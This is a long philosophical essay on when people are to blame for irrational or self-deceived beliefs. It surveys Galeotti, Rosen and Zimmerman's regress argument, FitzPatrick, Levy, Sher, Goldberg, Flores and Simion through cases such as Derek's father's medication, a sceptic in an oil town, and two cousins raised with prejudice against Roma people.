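Sher adds that the failure must come from the person's own attitudes and traits. Galeotti drops this condition because anyone can deceive themselves in the wrong circumstances. If John forgets his train ticket, he is responsible whether or not he is usually forgetful, but Anna is not responsible for missing a meeting because she is stuck in an elevator. Anna has nothing to learn from this, while John can answer the question "How could you do it?", see that he was at fault, and learn to be more careful. Galeotti takes this ability to respond to reasons afterwards as the sign that the person was acting as an agent at the time.

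Learning from a mistake afterwards is not a very reliable sign that someone was responsible for it. The feverish owner who was sure that his condemned ship was sound might be horrified when he recovered and resolve never again to make decisions when he is ill. He would have learned a lesson, but he was not responsible for what he believed in his delirium. Galeotti can exclude him because she also requires that nothing incapacitated the person at the time, but then that requirement excludes him, whether or not he learned anything. The opposite problem arises with a leader who never admits that the threat was imaginary. Galeotti could say that he is still able to see his mistake. But if the only evidence of that ability is that people use it, the most stubborn self-deceivers will be the hardest to hold responsible.

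Galeotti is more persuasive about prevention. Since good intentions often fail under pressure, she recommends that people bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. Friends tend to go along with a comforting belief, so a person might ask one of them beforehand to act as a referee and say plainly when the belief doesn't fit the evidence. A parliamentary committee could do the same for a government before momentous decisions, especially when the information is secret. Galeotti thinks someone who appoints a referee and then ignores the advice is more to blame.

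This restores some of the control that her theory of responsibility gives up. Ministers may be unable to think clearly at the height of a crisis, but in calmer times they can decide who will check their reasoning. If they know the danger and refuse to appoint anyone, we can blame them for ordinary negligence. How to divide the blame is a separate question, because a minister who could have demanded an independent review had far more influence than a junior analyst who went along with the others.

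Galeotti's *Political Self-Deception* examines Kennedy's policy on Cuba, Johnson and the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, and Bush and the weapons of mass destruction. Galeotti (2018), in *The Self-Deception of Political Leaders, Officials, and Governments*, answers the objection that such leaders simply lied by arguing that self-deception supplements lying and does not replace it. Leaders may mislead the public by repeating what they have come to believe, or they may use a self-deceived belief to justify a lie, as when they exaggerate the evidence for a threat because they have convinced themselves that it is real. *What is political about political self-deception?*, a comment on Galeotti's work, presses the realist objections and examines how self-deception differs from a failure of political judgement. The answer affects what we blame leaders for. A leader who lies about a threat knowingly misleads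 the public, while a self-deceived leader may be guilty only of believing too easily, although the war that follows may be just as destructive.

### The requirements for blame compared

The accounts disagree most clearly about Alberta, who had no plan to deceive herself and no doubts about the factory.

| Account | What blame requires | Is Alberta to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | The person deceives themselves knowingly | No |
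| Levy | They regard the matter as important and have some doubt about it | No |
| DeWeese-Boyd | The belief helps them to do wrong, and they could and should have taken more care | Yes |
| Nelkin | They could have responded to reasons to guard against the bias or to examine the belief; the degree of blame varies with the stakes, the cost and the difficulty | Probably, since the stakes are high and checking is easy |
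| Gibson | They intentionally fail to seek or take in available evidence because they want the belief to be true | Only if she thought of checking and chose not to |
| Galeotti | They miss evidence that they are going wrong, fall below a standard through their own doing, and can recognise the fault afterwards | Yes, if she can later see what she did wrong |

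## Believing irrationally without knowing it

Alberta would have been surprised to hear that her belief about the factory was irrational. So would most irrational believers, because they usually think they have good evidence. It is hard to keep believing something after seeing that the evidence does not support it, though some people do. A nervous passenger, for example, may admit that flying is safe and still be sure the plane will crash.

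"I didn't know" is often a good excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John had no way of knowing what the button did, it would be wrong to blame him. An irrational believer might similarly say that they didn't know how poor their evidence was. If that were always a good excuse, hardly anyone would be to blame for an irrational belief.

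The obvious reply is that ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for being ignorant. John would have a much weaker excuse if he had thrown away the instructions without reading them. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen accept this but argue that it undermines most of the blame we ordinarily place on people who do wrong without realising it.

### The regress argument

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if the owner had marked the boundary well and he carelessly missed the signs, but not if he looked out for signs and missed them anyway. So whether Ed is to blame for trespassing depends on whether he is to blame for not knowing where he was. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, argues that the same principle holds when people are ignorant of what is right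 and wrong.

Zimmerman published the full argument in 1997, and Rosen published his version in 2004. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A person who does wrong from ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs, so they are to blame for ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
3. If they did not know that this earlier act or omission was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on.
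4. So all blame must begin with something the person did while consciously believing that, all things considered, it was wrong.

Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. The argument is mainly about actions, but its second premise applies directly to beliefs, because the ignorance in question is often a false belief. If the argument is sound, a person is to blame for an irrational belief only if it results from a wrong they did knowingly. Zimmerman himself calls the view "pretty radical", according to Robichaud's (2025) review of his book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*.

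Zimmerman and Levy think that people rarely make themselves ignorant by doing something they know to be wrong. Rosen worries that we can almost never tell whether they have, since we cannot see into their minds and often cannot see clearly into our own. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) thinks Rosen exaggerates. Someone who plays internet chess when they should be working, and feels guilty while playing, knows they are doing something wrong. That seems right, but it only applies to people who had a moment of knowingly doing wrong, and many irrational believers probably never had one.

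### Following one belief back

Derek looks after his father, who has had a small stroke. The doctor prescribes blood-thinning tablets and explains that they make another stroke less likely. Derek has read on a website that such tablets cause strokes. He knows that the doctor trained for years and that the website's owner sells a rival remedy, but nobody taught him to check his sources, and he believes the website. He stops giving his father the tablets, and his father has a second stroke.

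Derek thought he was protecting his father, so according to the argument he is to blame for stopping the tablets only if he is to blame for his belief about them. He could have checked that belief by phoning a pharmacist, but he didn't. He saw nothing wrong with not phoning, because it has never occurred to him that people ought to check medical advice. So we have to ask whether he is to blame for not knowing that they should.

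When Derek was twenty-five, a friend who was a nurse offered to show him how to tell good medical advice from bad. He said no, and saw no more harm in it than in turning down a chess lesson. He thought so because of his upbringing. When he was nine and asked his parents how they knew something, they told him that a man on the radio had said it. A nine-year-old does nothing wrong by accepting that answer. The explanation of Derek's belief ends there and includes nothing that he did while knowing it was wrong, so he is not to blame for the belief or for stopping the tablets.

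Suppose instead that when the nurse made her offer, Derek thought, "I really ought to learn this, or one day I'll hurt somebody", and then stayed at home to watch football. The chain now ends with a wrong he did knowingly, and he could roughly foresee what might come of it. So he may be to blame for what happened to his father thirty years later. It is hard to believe that so much depends on whether he had that one thought. It is also odd that he would be less open to blame if he had never felt he ought to learn.

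Zimmerman could accept all this, since he already thinks many of our judgements about blame are mistaken. Anyone who wants to blame the original Derek has to show which premise is false.

### Arrogance, laziness and other vices

FitzPatrick's main example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter thinks it is acceptable to ruin poor families for profit. He has lived for years in the same town as people who disagree with him and dismisses their arguments as naive. Sometimes people like Potter keep themselves ignorant on purpose to have an excuse. Aquinas called this affected ignorance, and FitzPatrick expects Rosen to agree that it is blameworthy. But Potter may be too arrogant and complacent to listen. On Rosen's view he would then have an excuse, because he never thinks he is doing anything wrong.

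FitzPatrick rejects this. On his account, a person is to blame for ignorance if we could reasonably have expected them to avoid or correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed to because of akrasia or because they culpably indulged a vice such as arrogance, laziness or dogmatism. The person needn't know that they are neglecting a duty, but they must know in general that beliefs require critical scrutiny. Potter knows this, because he would never buy shares on the advice of a single analyst with an interest in the sale, but he doesn't apply the same standard to his moral views.

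This account makes Derek's life outside medicine relevant. If he gets three quotes before having his roof mended, and doesn't take any roofer's word for how bad the damage is, he knows why one should check what sellers say. FitzPatrick could then blame him for being too lazy to do the same with his father's tablets. If Derek believes everyone about everything, he lacks this general knowledge, and FitzPatrick agrees with Rosen that we would have to look further back.

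Levy replied in 2009 that we cannot reasonably expect people like Potter to do better. He argues that people can rationally do only what they can reach by reasoning from what they already believe. Potter does not regard his arrogance as a vice, so he sees no reason to correct it. He would listen to his critics only by luck or through a mistake in his reasoning, and we cannot fairly demand either. Similarly, Derek sees no reason to phone a pharmacist.

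In *Expecting Better of the Ignorantly Unreasonable*, Chappell (2010) objects that Levy overlooks the obvious possibility that Potter could revise his unreasonable beliefs. If they are unreasonable, he already has evidence that should lead him to better ones. He would reason better than before by following it, so doing so would not be a failure of reasoning. The objection fits irrational beliefs particularly well. Derek knows about the doctor's training and the website owner's remedy, and only has to put the two together. Levy could answer that having evidence is different from seeing what it supports. That is true, but if failing to see what one's evidence supports were always an excuse, every sincere mistake in reasoning would be excused.

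Robichaud questions how strong a reason the person must be able to see. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, he points out that drivers do not think they must check their brake lights before every journey, but may well think it would be good to. He thinks this is enough to expect a driver to check them, and to blame one who didn't if the lights fail and someone dies. Levy answers that if a person's reasons do not settle what to do, chance will play a decisive part in whether they check.

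A better reply to Levy may be that people can see a reason without drawing the right conclusion from it. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, discusses Zac, who steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. Zac can be to blame even if he never thinks that taking it is wrong, because he is conscious of something that counts against it. Levy himself wrote in 2014 that responsibility requires awareness of the facts that make an action morally significant, not awareness that it is wrong. Derek knew that his doctor and the website disagreed about something that could kill his father, so he was aware of the fact that made checking necessary, even though he never thought, "I ought to check." This reply keeps Levy's idea that we can't blame people for ignoring reasons hidden from them, but it counts far fewer reasons as hidden.

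James Montmarquet disputes the second premise instead. He argues that people directly control how carefully they form their beliefs, and so can be to blame for a careless belief even if they did nothing wrong earlier. He compares this with whistling carefully, where a person controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman replies that whistling is something people do, whereas a belief is a state that may result from what they do. Derek may control how long he thinks about the tablets without directly controlling what he concludes.

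### Unawareness that comes from the person

All these replies except Montmarquet's appeal to something Derek knew. Sher, whose theory Galeotti adapts to self-deception, thinks responsibility doesn't require such knowledge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Who Knew?* explains that Sher opposes what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing.

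One of Sher's examples is Joliet, who hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her son because she takes him for a burglar. She does not know that she is wrong not to look first. Another is Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long argument with the staff makes her forget the dog, and when she gets back she finds it unconscious. Sher expects us to hold both women responsible, and concludes that the searchlight view is false.

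Sher requires that the failure fall below a standard and come from the person's own attitudes and traits. Joliet meets the second condition because her tendency to panic is part of who she is. The standard depends on what she could have noticed and what she needed to notice to do her duty. Derek would probably be responsible on this view too. He had the evidence, his father's safety depended on his taking it seriously, and he missed it because he tends to believe whatever he read last.

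Smith objects that causing something is not the same as being responsible for it. If a failure counts against Joliet simply because it comes from her, it is unclear why she is blameworthy for it rather than just its cause. Levy adds that people don't notice or remember things by deciding to. He thinks that expecting Alessandra to remember the dog while nothing reminds her of it is expecting her to be lucky.

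Sher's condition about traits also does little to separate blameworthy beliefs from blameless ones, because nearly all irrational beliefs, except those caused by something like the shipowner's fever, come from the person's own attitudes and habits of thought. The distinction therefore depends mostly on whether the person falls below the relevant standard. This is clear when someone's life is at stake, as it was for Joliet and Derek, but it is much less clear what standard a person falls below by harmlessly believing that the Earth is flat.

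### What others are entitled to expect

Sanford Goldberg looks for the standard in what people may expect of one another. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, holds that a person should have known something if three conditions are met:

1. Someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what the person knows or how they inquire.
2. Meeting the expectation would require the person to know it.
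3. The person does not know it.

Some of these expectations arise whenever people do things together. According to *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, two people could not sensibly move a sofa together if neither could expect the other to form reliable beliefs about where it is. Others come with particular roles. In an example from *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, a review of Goldberg's 2018 book, patients might be entitled to expect their doctors to read every issue of the *British Medical Journal*. By the same reasoning, Derek's father could expect him to ask someone qualified before stopping the tablets, because Derek had taken charge of them. A neighbour who held the same belief but had no such role would not have let the father down in the same way.

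People can expect things of each other that they shouldn't. Derek's relatives, for example, might expect him to trust an uncle's remedies out of loyalty. Goldberg therefore counts only expectations that belong to legitimate practices. These practices must be fair and moral, have widely accepted standards, and help people form reliable beliefs.

Someone can fail to meet a legitimate expectation and still be blameless. FitzPatrick mentions a doctor who ought to have known about a side effect because a supplement to a medical journal described it, but whose nurse had accidentally thrown the supplement away. Her patients could reasonably expect her to know, so by Goldberg's conditions she should have known, but she has a complete excuse for not knowing.

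Her belief that the treatment was safe may also have fitted all the evidence she had, in which case it was not irrational. Goldberg thinks that evidence a person should have had can make their belief improper even if they never had it. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* defends the opposing view, that only the evidence a person has counts. We don't need to settle that dispute to answer questions about blame. Goldberg explains why Derek's father in particular has a complaint against him, but whether Derek is to blame also depends on whether he had a fair chance to meet the expectation.

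### When a motive hides the reason to check

Derek had nothing to gain from believing the website. If someone had suggested phoning a pharmacist, he would probably have done it. A person with a motivated belief is in a harder position, because the wish that makes them believe it also makes checking seem unnecessary.

This causes trouble for the regress argument. Clifford's shipowner at first thinks that perhaps he ought to have his ship overhauled, which looks like the sort of knowing wrong that Zimmerman and Rosen need. But Rosen distinguishes the akratic person, who keeps their judgement and acts against it, from the ordinary weak person, who loses confidence in it and comes to think the easier course is just as reasonable. The shipowner is weak in the second way. He may never think, "I ought to inspect her and I'm not going to," because each time he gets close to that thought, he finds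 another reason to feel reassured. So, as with Levy's demand for doubt, the better he is at reassuring himself, the better his excuse. This seems to be a strong reason to doubt that blame must always begin with akrasia.

FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who altered research data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem the right thing to do, because he needed grants to pay the people in his lab, who depended on him. He also hid what he was doing. FitzPatrick points out that the secrecy does not prove Poehlman thought he was doing wrong, since he may only have known that other people would think so. But even if we accept Poehlman's account, knowing that every colleague would object gave him an excellent reason to wonder whether he was right.

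Motives often keep people from seeing what a fact means, even when they know the fact. Sam knows that he loves his wife and that his friend had no reason to lie to him, but he does not connect either fact with how he is judging the evidence. His love would excuse him if blame required him to think, "I ought to check whether I'm being fair", but it may not if he only has to be aware of the facts that make a check necessary.

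Some philosophers suggest that motivated believers know more than they admit. Ishtiyaque Haji imagines Susan, who wants to fit in with her libertarian friends and so decides that she has no duty to pay her taxes. She finds their arguments weak and unconsciously still believes that she ought to pay. Haji thinks this unconscious belief is enough to make her blameworthy. He may be right about Susan, but the self-deceivers Mele describes never believe the truth, so any blame they deserve must have a different basis.

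### A duty to guard against bias

Most adults know that wishes can distort people's judgement. If knowing this gave them a duty to check their own beliefs, very few people could say they had no reason to do so. Levy could reply that people cannot work out from this general knowledge which of their beliefs are biased, so it gives them no reason to check any particular one.

Knowing how often such beliefs have been wrong can still give people a reason to check one. Suppose a woman knows that about one in ten of the things she has been sure of and badly wanted to be true turned out to be false. She cannot tell which of her present beliefs are false, but unless she has special grounds for trusting the latest one of this kind, she should allow about a 10% chance that it is false, however convincing it seems. That chance easily justifies a five-minute phone call if the belief is that her father's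 tablets are safe, but she doesn't need to check a belief that her team will win on Saturday.

Such a duty can't require people to check everything or to inquire until they are certain, because they would never finish. Rosen distinguishes ordinary prudence, which means taking the precautions normally required to protect others, from maximal prudence, which means doing everything one can. Ed could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office before his walk, but failing to do so was not negligent.

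How easy it would have been to check doesn't settle whether someone is to blame for not knowing, either. Rosen adds that somebody might have put a map of the property lines in Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could have found out where he was just by opening the bag, but he had no reason to look there. But we may blame an expert facing a very important decision for missing something extremely hard to find.

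Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues that people may normally rely on their minds to work properly. He thinks we can expect extra vigilance only from someone who is aware of the risk of a mental lapse in their circumstances and knows how to avoid it. He is writing about failures of memory and attention, but the conditions also seem reasonable for bias. Someone who knows their own weaknesses comes much closer to meeting them than someone who knows only that people in general are biased. FitzPatrick contrasts a doctor who forgets to double-check a chart for the first time in her life with one who often forgets. Only the second should already have arranged for a colleague to check her orders. Similarly, a man who has misjudged three business partners because he liked them ought to ask somebody else about the fourth.

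The person he asks should be someone who, like the referee Galeotti recommends, will say plainly what the evidence supports, and who preferably has never met the new partner. If he asks the right person and listens, he has done much of what we could expect of him, even if he still gets it wrong.

This makes the duty weakest for people who know least about themselves, which may seem too generous, since arrogant people often know little about themselves. Their excuse depends on whether they had a chance to learn. A man whose friends have told him for years that he never admits a mistake has had plenty of chances. An employer whose staff agree with everything he says has had fewer, although he could ask himself why they never disagree.

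## Misleading surroundings and upbringing as excuses

Many people's parents, teachers, friends and newspapers all tell them the same false thing. "She can't help it, look where she grew up," someone might say of such a person. This may mean that her belief is rational because it fits the evidence that reached her, in which case there is no fault to excuse. Or it may mean that her belief is irrational, but her surroundings made it so hard to do better that she has an excuse. Someone else might reject the remark and say that she had a fair chance to find out the truth and is to blame for not taking it.

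Buckley's Diligent Doug, whose leaders have cut off his access to evidence about climate change, believes rationally. But few communities are so closed. Most people who doubt climate change today could find out in a few minutes what climate scientists think, and it is less obvious that their doubts could be rational.

### Levy on trusting other people

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that such doubts are often rational. By a bad belief he means, roughly, one that conflicts with what the relevant experts think, although the evidence, or at least the experts' opinion, is widely available. He had started writing a book that explained such beliefs by failures of reasoning, but changed his mind. He compares people who hold bad beliefs to a visitor to a foreign city who reads the tourist office's map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

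Levy's argument depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far sources, experts or reasoning can be trusted. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Neither has found a mistake, but the disagreement gives both of them a reason to be less confident. Levy also discusses an experiment in which researchers asked lung specialists whether a patient needed a CT scan. 54% ordered one, but only 29% cancelled it when told that another doctor had already ordered it. The researchers thought the other doctor's decision should have been irrelevant, but Levy thinks the specialists were right to take it into account, because it was evidence of what a competent colleague had concluded.

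Hardly anyone can judge the climate evidence directly. Even climate scientists rely on data and models from fields they know little about. So nearly everyone has to defer to somebody, and it is sensible to defer to people who seem competent and benevolent. Levy concludes that where the signs of competence and benevolence are misleading, people can follow them rationally and end up with false beliefs.

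### A sceptic in an oil town

Ray repairs pumps in a town whose economy depends on oil. He has heard that burning oil is heating the planet, but he cannot interpret an ice core or check a climate model. On Levy's account, he still has plenty of evidence, and nearly all of it is higher-order.

Ray knows that his workmates, who are sensible about most things, don't believe in climate change. His congressman and the presenters he watches share his values and defend his job, whereas the people who warn about the climate seem to come from universities that look down on towns like his. (In a 2017 survey that Levy cites, 58% of Republicans and Republican leaners thought that colleges had a negative effect on the country, compared with 19% on the Democratic side.) It is reasonable for Ray to give more weight to people who are on his side, because they have less reason to exploit him.

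The politicians he most admires and the apparent experts he sees on television dismiss the whole idea, so prestige also favors rejecting it. So does what looks to him like a consensus, since nearly everyone he hears from in a week agrees. Finally, nobody around him is acting as if there were an emergency, which Levy counts as a kind of unspoken testimony that there isn't one.

People who accept climate science mostly do the same thing, but they trust different people. Levy mentions Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who came to accept it partly because of visits to American bases in Antarctica. Scientists there showed him their evidence, and Levy suspects that living alongside them and learning to trust them also helped.

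Each of Ray's reasons carries some weight, but perhaps not much. If forty neighbours all got their opinion from the same television programme, their agreement adds little to what the programme said. Levy answers a similar worry by saying that people filter what they hear for plausibility, so another person's agreement nearly always adds something. That may be so, but Ray has to weigh his neighbours' agreement against that of climate scientists, which is also higher-order evidence and of a much better kind. His disbelief is rational, and not merely understandable, only if he has a reason to discount what the scientists say.

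### Epistemic pollution

Levy thinks that people in Ray's position often have such a reason. To tell real experts from false ones, people look at qualifications, track records, honesty, skill in argument and the agreement of other experts. Levy uses the term "epistemic pollution" for anything that makes these signs unreliable. Some of this pollution is deliberate imitation of real expertise. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of the official panel's. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals.

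Genuine research can mislead too. In a model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, propagandists publicise only those real, well-conducted studies that happen to favour their side. Even policy makers who also hear from the scientists can become more and more convinced of something false while the scientists converge on the truth.

Once people know that such things go on, they have a reason to trust genuine experts less. Suppose Ray looks into the matter. He reads that in 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and that one researcher had written about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He also reads that three inquiries found no misconduct, but he would expect that result if scientists protect one another. Someone who distrusts vaccines can reason in the same way about Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper alleged a link between the MMR vaccine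 and autism. The paper was retracted and Wakefield lost the right to practise medicine. This discredits him in the eyes of people who trust the medical authorities, but people who distrust them see a brave dissenter being punished. Given their distrust, they have little reason to change their minds, like the person who stayed 94% sure after hearing from a source they thought little of.

Levy writes that "we can hardly blame" ordinary people who lose confidence in science for such reasons. Well-informed people are misled too. In the early 1990s the historian of science Naomi Oreskes taught students at Dartmouth "both sides" of a supposed debate about acid rain, using arguments that scientists had already refuted. She later co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of how industries create such debates.

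If Levy is right about Ray, then Ray, like the shipowner whose surveyor passed the ship, has a justification rather than an excuse. But the argument shows only that someone like Ray could be rational. Levy holds that people follow these signs mainly to get things right, not just to fit in, yet Thaler's experiment suggests that people's politics can also bias whom they trust. If Ray accepts what university scientists tell him about his heart or his well water and distrusts them only when they talk about oil, his livelihood probably explains his distrust better than the pollution does, though both may play a part.

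### Reasoning that protects an identity

Levy defends people like Ray by playing down the role of motives. Flores (2025), in *Identity-protective reasoning*, accepts the role of motives but still defends some motivated reasoning. Identity-protective reasoning is reasoning motivated by the wish to defend a social identity, such as nationality, gender or party membership. A man who associates meat with masculinity may examine a study in favour of vegetarian diets much more critically than one against them, and think of other explanations for its results. Most philosophers regard this as irrational, because the wish to defend an identity has nothing to do with whether the study is right.

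Part of Flores's defence is that people who want to defend a view often find better arguments for it than neutral people do, so a group whose members defend different views may consider more of the relevant reasons. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and people have to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The answer is the 8 and the red card. Only about 9% of people get it right alone, but in one experiment every group whose members had all started with wrong answers got it right after discussion. Stubbornness can also stop people from abandoning a good idea while the evidence is against it. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, other scientists ridiculed them because the evidence suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach.

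Flores attaches four conditions to this defence. Evidence must bear on the question, people must give up their view if the evidence against it becomes strong enough, the groups must share evidence and listen to each other, and their reasoning must otherwise be sound. Flores allows that partisans in the United States may not listen to each other enough. Even where all four conditions hold, a benefit to the group does not settle how to judge its members, since we might be glad that a stubborn scientist existed and still think he reasoned badly.

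A further defence of individuals is that their bias can help to correct bias in the evidence. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was extremely dangerous for women. Women were not allowed to compete, so there was little evidence to the contrary. Flores uses the philosopher Catharine Saint-Croix's term "evidential oppression" for situations in which the available evidence disproportionately reflects an ideology that oppresses a group. A woman who took the doctors' evidence at face value would have believed something false. Pride in being a woman, if it had led her to look for flaws in their arguments, would have helped to correct for the biased evidence.

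Flores thinks this is permissible, because the rules for good conditions may not suit bad ones. Someone who loves cappuccino but hates plain espresso should make an espresso if there is milk in the house, but not if there isn't. Similarly, people should normally take evidence at face value, but perhaps not when it is systematically slanted against them. Flores does not extend this permission to dominant groups. A man who dismissed evidence that women could run long distances, because it threatened his idea of manhood, would have added his own bias to one that already favoured him.

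Conspiracy theorists also think that powerful people have distorted the evidence. Flores accepts that they could misuse the argument, and that people cannot rely on the permission to guide their own reasoning, because it depends on whether the evidence really is distorted. This dependence makes the permission a poor test of blame. The runner and the conspiracy theorist may have reasoned in the same way from equally good grounds for suspicion, though only the runner was right. Flores can say that only the runner's reasoning was permissible, but it would be harsh to add that only the conspiracy theorist is to blame.

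### Evidence that a person never takes in

Clifford asked whether it is wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion asks whether it is wrong not to believe something when sufficient evidence supports it and nothing defeats that evidence. Simion argues that people have an obligation to believe in such cases. On this view, a person's evidence includes facts that the person is in a position to know and that make the claim more probable, even if the person has not taken them in.

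Simion (2024), in *Evidence One Has and the Impermissibility of Resistance*, supports this with the case of a mathematics professor who thinks that people of colour are less intelligent than white people. When he asks a question, his attention goes to the white students, so he never notices the Black students who raise their hands, and he concludes that they are not very active in class. If his evidence included only what he had noticed, he would have no evidence against this conclusion, and he could improve his position by becoming so prejudiced that he noticed even less. Simion thinks this can't be right, and that the raised hands are part of his evidence even though he doesn't notice them.

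Flores's review, *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, explains the theory behind this by comparing hearts with lungs. A heart only has to pump the blood inside the body, but lungs have to take in enough oxygen as well as process it. Simion thinks the mind is like the lungs, and its function is to produce knowledge. A mind that fails to take in easily available facts is malfunctioning, even if everything seems in order from the inside. Whether a fact is easily available depends on what people in general can take in, so someone who is lazy or finds the fact uncomfortable is not exempt.

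Still, not everyone with misleading evidence is a malfunctioning believer. Simion describes Neda, who resists evidence because she is too anxious about relying on scientists to accept their word that vaccines are safe. In another version, nearly everyone in Neda's community says that vaccines are unsafe, and these people have always been reliable before. This gives her a good reason to be less confident that vaccines are safe, although the word of ordinary people may not outweigh that of experts. Simion suspects that justified rejection of this kind is more common than real resistance. By the same reasoning, Ray may be entitled to be less sure of climate science than a scientist is, but probably not to be confident that it is false.

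Even if Simion is right that people who resist evidence breach an obligation, they may not be to blame for it. We don't blame people with asthma for taking in too little air. Simion's own examples of resistance include someone too tired to notice a cup in plain view and someone too depressed to take in evidence that their life is going well. The standard is what people in general can take in, so a particular person may fall short of it without being able to do better. They are to blame only if they could have taken in the evidence and had a fair chance to do so.

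In the review, Flores admires the theory but questions its foundations. Evolution may have favoured minds that produce knowledge when it is useful and comforting falsehoods when it is not. If so, it is unclear why producing knowledge should be their function. A biological function also doesn't by itself oblige anyone to do anything. The function of the uterus is to nourish a fetus, but nobody with a uterus is obliged to become pregnant. Flores suggests that epistemic norms may instead get their authority from people's need to rely on one another for information. This would also help explain why anyone might complain about another person's resistance to evidence, since an unreliable informant lets other people down in a way that a badly working organ does not.

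Flores also points out that much resistance to evidence happens after a person has taken it in. Martin took in every word of his daughter's test results, so his problem was different from that of lungs that take in too little oxygen.

### Two cousins with the same prejudice

Karel and Jana are cousins who grew up in the same village. Their parents, their teacher and the priest all told them that Roma people steal. The local newspaper mentioned a thief's background only when he was Roma, and no Roma lived nearby. At eighteen, both cousins believed what they had heard.

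Karel stayed in the village, but Jana moved to the city, where she has managed a bakery for six years with three Roma colleagues. She counts the till every night, and it has never been short on their shifts. One of them once found a customer's wallet with a month's wages in it and ran down the street to return it. Jana still thinks Roma people steal, and she locks up her handbag only when those three are working.

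At eighteen the cousins were in much the same position as the visitor with the tampered map. They trusted people who loved them and who were right about most things, so Levy could call their belief rational. Simion would probably be lenient too. She discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a man who was taught on a secluded island that astrology is a good way to form beliefs. He has no access to any evidence that it isn't, so Simion does not count him as resisting evidence.

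The cousins' belief may still have been irrational. What they had heard supported, at most, the view that theft was common among Roma people, and they believed something much more sweeping. But if their belief was irrational, they had a good excuse, because few eighteen-year-olds would have noticed the difference in a village where nobody ever questioned the belief.

Levy's defence of Ray does not extend to Jana, because Levy also holds that people combine what others tell them with direct evidence that is near and clear enough for them to use. Jana has such evidence because she can count a till, whereas Ray can't check a climate model. Her whole family still says the same thing, and three honest colleagues are too small a sample to show that no Roma person steals. But six years with them should have made her doubt what she learned as a child, and they leave her no reason to lock up her handbag.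 Levy and Simion can therefore agree that her belief is irrational.

They might disagree if Jana were more like the professor. Suppose she is so sure of her view that she has never noticed who was working on the nights when the till balanced. Her belief would then fit everything she had noticed. It would be strange if failing to notice put her in a better position, and Simion's view seems right on this point. Someone misled by their surroundings is still partly to blame if they never look at the evidence that would correct them.

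Flores's argument doesn't help Jana either, because she belongs to the majority, which the newspaper's bias already favours. One of her Roma colleagues, who reads the same crime reports and looks hard for what they leave out, has a much better claim to the permission.

Jana can revise her opinions of people, as she does whenever a supplier turns out to be better than his reputation. She has had clear evidence for six years, and nothing has stopped her from thinking about it. So she is to blame for still holding the belief, while Karel, on what we know so far, is not. (Adams, who reproaches the Hitler Youth graduate for the content of his convictions, would presumably reproach them both, and anyone who accepts the regress argument might excuse them both.)

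### What each excuse requires

Karel has met no evidence against his belief, though he could have found some online in a few minutes. His main excuse is that nothing in his life gave him a reason to look. That excuse gets weaker as soon as something does. If Jana tells him about the wallet one Christmas, he has a reason to wonder whether he is wrong, though a single story from the city is much less evidence than she has seen for herself.

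People also appeal to what they would lose by disagreeing with those around them. A farmhand in the village might lose his job if he defended the Roma. This would excuse him for keeping quiet, but not obviously for agreeing, since he could think what he liked in private. The risk matters more for its indirect effects. Other villagers with doubts will keep quiet for the same reason, so the village seems unanimous to Karel when it isn't, and he has less evidence than he would in a freer place. Hiding an opinion from one's family for years is also hard, which gives people a strong motive not to form one. How far that excuses them depends on how much they stand to lose. Someone whose parents would throw them out has a better excuse than someone who would face a few awkward dinners.

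The third excuse is that nobody taught the person how to check what they hear, as nobody taught Derek. This excuse may be weaker than it sounds. Levy reports that critical thinking courses have only small, short-lived benefits, and that better-educated Republicans are less likely than other Republicans to accept the scientific consensus on climate change. If so, such a course might not have changed Ray's mind. He lacks a good idea of whom to trust, which people mostly pick up from those around them. The excuse would not help Jana, who needs no training to see that her till is not short.

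### Choosing one's own sources

Levy's visitor got his map from the tourist office and had no reason to doubt it. Suppose he had instead looked at three maps and chosen the one that put his hotel just around the corner, because he was tired and wanted that to be true. Even if he followed that map perfectly, he could hardly complain that it misled him.

Children do not choose their parents or schools, so the cousins' excuse at eighteen still holds. Adults choose many of their sources, but they can still have an excuse. Ray watches a particular channel because he trusts its presenters, much as he might choose a doctor. If Levy is right, that choice can be as rational as the beliefs it leads to. Whether a person is excused depends on why they chose the source and whether they could foresee how it would affect their beliefs.

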